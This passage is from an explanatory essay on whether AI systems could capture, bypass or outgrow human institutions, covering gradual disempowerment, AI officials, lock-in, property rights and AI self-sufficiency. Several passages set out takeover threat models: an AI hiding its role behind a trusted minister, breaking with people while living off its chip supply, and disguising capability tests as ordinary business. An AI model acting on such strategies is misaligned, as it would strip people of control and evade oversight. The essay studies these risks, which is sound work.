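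This could happen even if no AI wanted it. Governments would have ordinary reasons to replace people with AI. Besides saving money, AI officials would not take bribes or build up their own followings, and a country that kept human staff might fall behind its rivals. Taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income, an obvious remedy, could make things worse by leaving people more dependent than ever on a state that needed them less.

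An AI that sought power would not need to remove a minister who already signed whatever it recommended. It would control the office in practice, while the minister kept the title and the public's obedience.

### Would people go along with it?

One objection is that institutions depend on people's consent, which they can withdraw. On 13 March 1920, Wolfgang Kapp and a force of rebel soldiers took over Berlin and declared a new government. Civil servants refused to carry out his instructions, the central bank refused to give him money, and workers across Germany went on strike. Although he held the government buildings, Kapp could not govern, and he gave up after four days.

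Refusing to cooperate does not always succeed. After Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021, large numbers of doctors, teachers and railway workers stopped working for the state. The strikes weakened the generals but did not remove them, and armed opponents later took much of the country.

People could protect themselves from an AI by withholding consent only if they knew it was giving the orders, expected enough others to refuse, and still did work it needed. An AI acting through a trusted official might hide its role for a long time, and automation would gradually end its need for human work. The objection that an AI would need people's consent is therefore strong while people do most of the work, and gets weaker as machines replace them.

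People might also have too little time to organise. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) imagines a century of technological change happening in ten years, while human thinking and official timetables stay as slow as before. It compares this to a normal century in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. But Kapp's opponents needed only a few days to organise, because they could all see what he had done. If a change were slow or hidden, people would have more time but no obvious day to go on strike.

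Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for leaving out most of this resistance. They describe many ways in which one loss of human influence leads to another, but hardly any in which a loss provokes people to reverse it. Jedlička expects people to form movements for and against AI, and countries with different laws and welfare systems to diverge. He uses "social singularity" to mean the point at which society's reaction to the mere prospect of very advanced AI is strong enough to redirect its development.

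Jedlička is right that a smooth decline is unlikely. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI and won limits on its use, and workers in other skilled professions may be as able to organise. But conflict does not guarantee that people keep control. The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines from 1811, did not stop the mechanisation of their trade. Jedlička accepts that such revolts often had little lasting effect, and that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before people rebelled.

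Strikes and tax boycotts work because employers need workers and governments need money. Kulveit and colleagues expect that to change, so the two accounts differ mainly about timing. If people react while employers and governments still depend on them, Jedlička's objection could be decisive. Differences between countries may also help, since a disaster in one would warn the others, unless the countries that automated fastest became strong enough to dominate the rest.

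### Could AIs join institutions lawfully?

Matthew Barnett, who doubted that copies of an AI would act as one, also doubts that AIs would need to seize anything. He expects a future with many competing humans, companies and AIs, and no clear line between a human side and an AI side. In that world, an AI could often get more by trading, bargaining and campaigning for legal rights than by risking a war. Barnett thinks people should give AIs a place in existing legal institutions, partly so that no shared grievance unites them.

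Under his proposal, an AI could own property and sue in court. It would then benefit from institutions that already work, as it would if it captured them, and would have a reason to preserve them. The difficulty is that power might have to change hands quickly. Suppose AIs could own property but not vote, and within a few years they held more than 95 percent of all capital. Governments would be tempted to tax most of it away, and the AIs would foresee this. An AI that expected a newer model to replace it soon might be unwilling to wait for a political settlement.

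Giving AIs the vote would be no simpler. One person, one vote works because nobody can create a million adult citizens overnight, but an AI company could create a million copies of a model. Barnett agrees that a rapid shift of power is a problem, and favours institutions flexible enough to adapt to it. Even if they did adapt, a lawful transfer of power could leave people with very little influence, since everything Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen without anyone breaking a law.

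### What have governments handed over so far?

It is hard to say how much decision-making governments had delegated to AI by late 2026, because the best-known evidence comes from scandals and announcements rather than systematic counts. Most of the scandals involve simpler software. From 2015, Australia's "Robodebt" scheme used estimates of people's average income to judge whether they had been overpaid welfare, and automatically demanded repayment from hundreds of thousands of them. The government conceded in 2019 that this was unlawful. In the Netherlands, the tax authority used a risk-scoring program to help select parents for fraud checks, and officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of families. The cabinet resigned over the affair in 2021.

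Many Australians paid debts they did not owe because the demands came from a government department. They could not tell that no official had checked the calculation. The department's reputation gave a faulty formula authority it would not have had on its own, and an AI in the same position would benefit in the same way. But both schemes eventually ended because journalists, lawyers and politicians took up the victims' cases.

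More recent plans give AI a larger part. In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced that it would use AI to help draft and revise laws, which it expected to make lawmaking 70 percent faster. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella minister for public procurement, and said it would gradually take over decisions on government contracts to prevent corruption. The decree appointing the government made Rama responsible for the system, so a human still legally held the power.

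However, legal responsibility is a poor measure of who decides. An official who approves every AI recommendation has delegated the decision, even if the law says otherwise. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make. A similar measure for governments, including how often officials overrule the AI's advice, would be a better guide to who decides than the appointment of an AI minister.

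### How long could AI-run institutions last?

If an AI did gain control of a state, its rule might be unusually hard to end. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) considers a future with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. It argues that institutions run by such systems could pursue the same goals for millions of years, but does not predict that this will happen.

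It starts from why past governments have not lasted. Foreign powers invade, as Spain did when the Aztec empire was about a century old. Leaders die, and their successors want different things. New technologies change people's values or strengthen new groups, and soldiers or citizens rebel. A dominant world government run by AI might face none of these threats. It would have no foreign rivals, its staff would not age, no rebel group could match its forces, and none of its guards would change sides.

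It is uncertain how much difference each of these changes would make. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But the paper also cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that without ageing the average dictator would have stayed in power only about four years longer.

Computers can also preserve instructions far more reliably than people can. Suppose an institution keeps five copies of a record, each with a 1 percent chance of corruption, and follows the majority. If the copies fail independently, the majority will be wrong about once in 100,000 cases. The institution could store whole AI systems in the same way. When a new problem arose, it could start an original copy, unchanged since it was stored, and ask it what to do.

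This method protects an institution's goals from accidents, but not from mistakes that all the copies share, such as a flaw in the original training. AI systems also have to learn from experience, which could gradually change their goals. Today's models can be very changeable. Rehm found that a single sentence reversed how most agents voted. *AGI and Lock-in* treats the control of AI goals as the least certain part of its argument, but still argues that an institution could probably prevent such drift if it wanted to. Its most confident claims are about a society that stays on Earth and is willing to give up economic and technological progress.

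Durable institutions could also protect people. A society might use the same methods to make basic rights permanent while leaving everything else open to democratic change. Rival countries may not trust each other to keep an agreement, just as the corrupt minister could not trust the traders to keep paying him. They could solve this problem by jointly building an AI to enforce the agreement. But they would first have to agree on what the AI should do, and each would need a way to check that nobody had given it a secret loyalty.

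## Could an AI do without human institutions?

People often bypass a state service by making their own arrangements, such as sending money through a trusted broker instead of a bank. An AI could do the same. Some writers expect it to go much further and stop needing people at all, because it would have its own factories, power stations and weapons.

### Private arrangements

The Maghribi traders were Jewish merchants from North Africa, Sicily and Spain who did business around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. A merchant in Old Cairo could avoid a voyage by asking another trader to sell his goods in Palermo. But the agent could report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference, and the merchant, more than a thousand miles away, would struggle to prove it.

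Greif (1993), in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, argues that the traders solved this problem by forming a coalition. Members hired only each other as agents, and never hired anyone who had cheated a member. Following these rules was in each merchant's own interest. A modest commission was enough to keep a trader with a clean record honest, because he expected years of further commissions. A merchant would have had to pay more to keep a known cheat honest, since the cheat had little future business to lose.

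Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, reexamined the letters that survived in a Cairo synagogue and found much more evidence of law in them. The traders set up formal partnerships and used both Jewish and Muslim courts. In some disputes the authorities sent soldiers to make a debtor pay. Greif replied in *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* (2008) that the law had only a marginal role in controlling distant agents, and that his critics kept citing cases unrelated to trade. In the published version of their article, Edwards and Ogilvie still deny that a coalition existed, but accept that some traders belonged to a network of trusted associates that helped enforce agreements.

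So reputation probably helped the Maghribi traders do business, though it is hard to say how much. It did not protect them from rulers. According to Reason's *Trading on Reputation*, a later ruler of Egypt barred non-Muslims from trade with the Far East, and the Maghribi traders merged into the wider Jewish community.

Hawala, a way of sending money that is common in the Middle East and South Asia, also depends on reputation. A worker in Dubai gives cash to a broker, who contacts a partner in Kabul, who pays the worker's family. No money has crossed the border yet, so the first broker owes the second. They cancel most such debts against transfers in the other direction and settle the rest in cash, goods or an ordinary bank transfer. A broker who failed to pay would soon have no partners.

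Hawala can operate where banks barely exist, but it still needs currencies that people accept, telephones, and often a bank account somewhere. In November 2001 the United States froze the assets of al-Barakaat, Somalia's largest money-transfer firm, on suspicion of financing terrorism. The firm had to shut down, even though Somalia had no working central government that could have closed it.

The Dubai International Financial Centre is a more formal example. In 2004 the United Arab Emirates amended its constitution so that financial zones could have their own civil and commercial law. Dubai then set up English-language common-law courts in the new centre, with a retired English appeal judge as the first chief justice. This transplant took hold quickly, probably because the banks and law firms using it already knew the system. But the courts exist because the ruler of Dubai wants them, and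 he appoints their judges. The country's criminal law also still applies in the zone, and a creditor who wants to seize property elsewhere in Dubai needs the ordinary courts' help.

In all three cases, people replaced one thing that states provide and relied on states for much of the rest. The Taliban's courts needed less from the Afghan government because they had their own armed men, but that made them part of a rival state. An AI could build a reputation with suppliers or choose the law that governed its contracts. Doing so would free it from a particular bank or court, but it would still depend on human institutions in general.

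### Why an AI might have little use for politics

The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think a superintelligent AI would no longer depend on human institutions. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that building one would lead to human extinction. In an online supplement, *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, they consider the hope that AIs would preserve human law because they needed law themselves.

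They first doubt that there would be several AIs of similar power. One might get so far ahead that it had nobody to bargain with, or several might jointly build a successor that they all trusted. Even if many AIs did need property rights, they could respect each other's property and ignore ours, just as a farmer can take eggs from his hens without his neighbours thinking him a thief. AIs might also be able to inspect each other's minds for dishonesty, and people could not take part in agreements that relied on this.

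Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give most of the property to mice and require the human residents to obey the mice's decisions. Nobody could say when this arrangement would break down or what would replace it, but it would be very surprising if the mice still held power years later. Yudkowsky and Soares think laws that left people in charge of much more capable machines would not last either.

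*The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), a lecture abstract from the University of Oxford, reaches a related conclusion by considering what law is for. Rules help people because people have limited memories, favour their friends and find it hard to coordinate in large numbers. Agents without these weaknesses would have less reason to value the rule of law.

Some forum writers go further and doubt that an AI would want to rule at all. They argue that politics is slow, and that an AI whose machines could build more machines would not need anyone's vote or obedience. Others reply that this depends on how fast AI improves. If the last stages of improvement took months or years, an AI might capture a government to gain resources and protect itself until it no longer needed one.

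Daniel Kokotajlo expects companies and governments themselves to build an economy run by robots, according to Rodriguez's summary of an interview with him, because whoever did so first would gain enormous economic and military advantages. An AI might therefore not need a secret plan to get the machines. It would be able to pursue its goals better without people only after that economy was built.

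This is a strong argument about what could eventually happen. The mice lose their city because the human residents can already do everything the city needs. An AI that still relied on people to repair its power lines would be in a weaker position than those residents, even if it were much smarter than the people it relied on.

### Would an AI gain by keeping people?

Even an AI that could take everything might choose not to. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson 2025) considers an AI that cares only about making paperclips and needs zinc that people own. If people can punish theft, and would lose less by punishing it than by allowing it, the AI pays for the zinc. If they can't punish it, they may be able to move to the territory of a rival AI that takes less. An AI with no rivals would have a reason to leave people enough to keep them working. If it had no long-term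 interest in their output, people could refuse to produce more than they needed until it paid in advance. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires an AI that people can neither punish nor escape, and that cares little about the future.

Patience protects people only while they produce something that the AI cannot get more efficiently without them. Suppose, for illustration, that people produce goods worth 100 a year beyond what they need to live. An AI could seize all 100 once, after which nobody would produce a surplus again, or it could take 40 every year. Taking 40 a year brings it more by the third year, so a patient AI would tax people and let them live. But if machines on the same land would bring the AI 60 a year, it would gain by replacing the people, and the more patient it was, the more willing it would be to give up goods now to build the machines. Yudkowsky and Soares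 expect people to lose this protection, since they write in *Resources for Chapter 5* that humans are not the most efficient solution to almost any problem.

The same difficulty affects some proposals to give AIs legal rights of the kind Barnett favours. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that such rights would let AIs and humans make many small trades, and that both sides would come to value peace. But Guive Assadi points out in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026) that their argument assumes AIs still want to employ people, for example to maintain data centres.

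In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi suggests a reason AIs might respect human property even after they no longer need human work. Alaska's wealth, excluding federal property, is roughly $1 trillion, and the other 49 states could take it by amending the constitution. He thinks they refrain mainly because nobody would feel their own property was safe afterwards. AIs that owned property might leave human owners alone for the same reason. Assadi accepts that this argument fails if a single AI dominates, or if AIs coordinate so well that they don't need property rights. He thinks perfect coordination is unlikely, partly because neural networks are opaque even to themselves, which would make it hard for AIs to check each other's honesty.

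Alaska is a generous comparison because Alaskans are American citizens, so a person in Ohio can easily imagine being next, whereas AIs might just as easily imagine that only humans would be next. Assadi's historical cases suggest when that would happen. Some royal families in British India, where conquerors and local rulers could negotiate, kept their lands until 1948. Settlers took everything in Tasmania, where a powerful society suddenly met a small and isolated one. He expects people to be safer if many different AIs gradually join human organisations than if a separate society of AIs appears all at once.

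### Can institutions hold AI back?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case that institutions will limit what AI can do. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and rejects treating it as something like a separate species. They do not mean that its effects will be small, as a passage quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2025) makes clear.

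In a later guide on their site, *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that many steps lie between building a more capable model and changing society. AI does good or harm when somebody uses it, so companies, regulators and voters have many chances to shape the result. They think this would still be true even if AI systems began to improve themselves, because many limits on a system's power lie outside the system.

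Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference describe what slows each stage. Developers have already used what models could easily learn from the internet, so AI now has to learn from practice. This can be slow, and self-driving cars took decades. Organisations also have to change. When factories first bought electric motors, many put one where the steam engine had been. The large gains came much later, after owners rearranged the work around many small motors. Sometimes laws and social norms have to change too.

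*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a gradual start does not make AI continuous with earlier inventions. The factory example is also limited, because it explains why human managers were slow to reorganise human workers. Similar slowness would delay the building of an automated industry, but an AI that already ran one could rearrange its factories without persuading anybody.

The forum writer Otto Barten states the opposing view that an intelligence needs society's help to become powerful, and that society will help only an intelligence aligned with it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) similarly distinguishes ability from resources, authority and coordination, and argues that high ability alone does not make a system dangerous.

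The first half of Barten's claim is convincing for any AI that operates in a world run by people, but the second half is weaker. People often cooperate with things whose purposes they have not checked, as Australians did when they paid Robodebt's false demands. Barten himself makes an exception for takeovers in which a company or government helps the AI.

### What does a data centre get from institutions?

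A data centre is a building full of the computers that AI runs on. It stands on land registered in someone's name and draws power under a contract. Its operator pays bills through banks, relies on the police to deter intruders, and imports parts through customs. An AI that wanted to keep a data centre running could try to buy each of these things, replace it or go without.

| What the data centre receives | Could an AI buy it? | Could it replace it? | Could it go without? |
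|---|---|---|---|
| Title to land | Yes, through a company or person that holds it | By defending the site with force | Only if nobody could evict it |
| Power contract | Yes | With its own generators, which need parts and often fuel | No, except briefly on batteries and backup fuel |
| Payments | Yes, through a company's bank account | Partly, with cryptocurrency | Only once it buys nothing from people |
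| Policing | It can hire guards, but they rely on police and courts | With armed machines | Only if nobody could or would attack |
| Spare parts from abroad | Yes, while suppliers and customs officers allow it | With its own mines and factories | Until the existing parts wear out |

Buying is the easiest option today, and every purchase relies on institutions. Even the most promising replacement on the list would remove only part of that reliance. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (Veitch, 2025) describes AI agents that hold money on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no bank controls, and argues that states will find these agents very hard to regulate. Such an agent could pay for computing time without a bank account. But the electricity company has to pay wages and taxes in ordinary money, so somebody must still exchange the blockchain money for ordinary money.

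The replacements also depend on each other, since generators need parts and parts need factories. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, automated production would require robots, chips, chip factories, refined silicon, machine tools, a great deal of energy, and roads and bridges to connect it all. In *The Silicon Leash*, dnhkng argues that even a superintelligence would depend on human suppliers for a time because it would need advanced chips. On that argument, an AI that replaced only its bank and its guards would still need those suppliers.

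According to a post on AI Impacts, an AI that killed everyone today would probably doom itself, because people run the grid and AI chips last only about five to seven years. A commenter objects that the post overlooks obvious ways an AI could ease these problems. One is to live off existing supplies. Suppose an AI controls 100,000 chips and 15 percent of those remaining fail each year, which gives an average life within the post's range. Half would still work after a little over four years, and a tenth after about fourteen. An AI that could manage with 10,000 chips would therefore have much longer to learn to make new ones than an AI that needed 50,000. It could break with people before it was self-sufficient, as long as it was confident of becoming so before its supplies ran out.

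### How many people would it need?

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss when this dependence might end. Cotra calls AI self-sufficient if it could maintain and expand its own population after every human had died. She guesses that sustaining today's AI takes tens of millions of people, and she wants researchers to track how that number changes.

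Lee expects the last few people to be the hardest to replace. A robot may do 99 percent of a job at a mine in Chile, but somebody has to be there for the remaining 1 percent, as at forests, telephone poles and crawl spaces all over the world. Much of what workers know is also unwritten. For example, thousands of workers in Taiwan's chip factories know which settings keep a particular machine running. Cotra replies that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on such profitable work, and that a sufficiently capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error.

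The number of people an AI needs matters because it affects what kind of cooperation the AI would need. Tens of millions of strangers on several continents can work together only through contracts, money, borders and courts, so an AI that relied on them would have to keep those institutions working. A few thousand people are more like North's village, because an AI could watch them all and pay or threaten each one directly. Cotra thinks that at that point a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough for a takeover. An AI could therefore stop needing human institutions while it still needed a few thousand people.

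Until then, people could in principle refuse to supply it. But Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people can also come to depend on the AI. A hospital network or a power company may keep the legal right to switch an AI off long after losing the staff who could do the work instead.

People might also fail to notice how much less the AI itself depended on them. AI Impacts argues that a cautious AI would want to test whether it could run a grid and make chips before it acted against anyone, and that people could spot such a test more easily than a hidden motive. That would be true of a secret chip factory, but a manufacturer that put robots on its night shift to save money would be running much the same test, and it would look like ordinary business.
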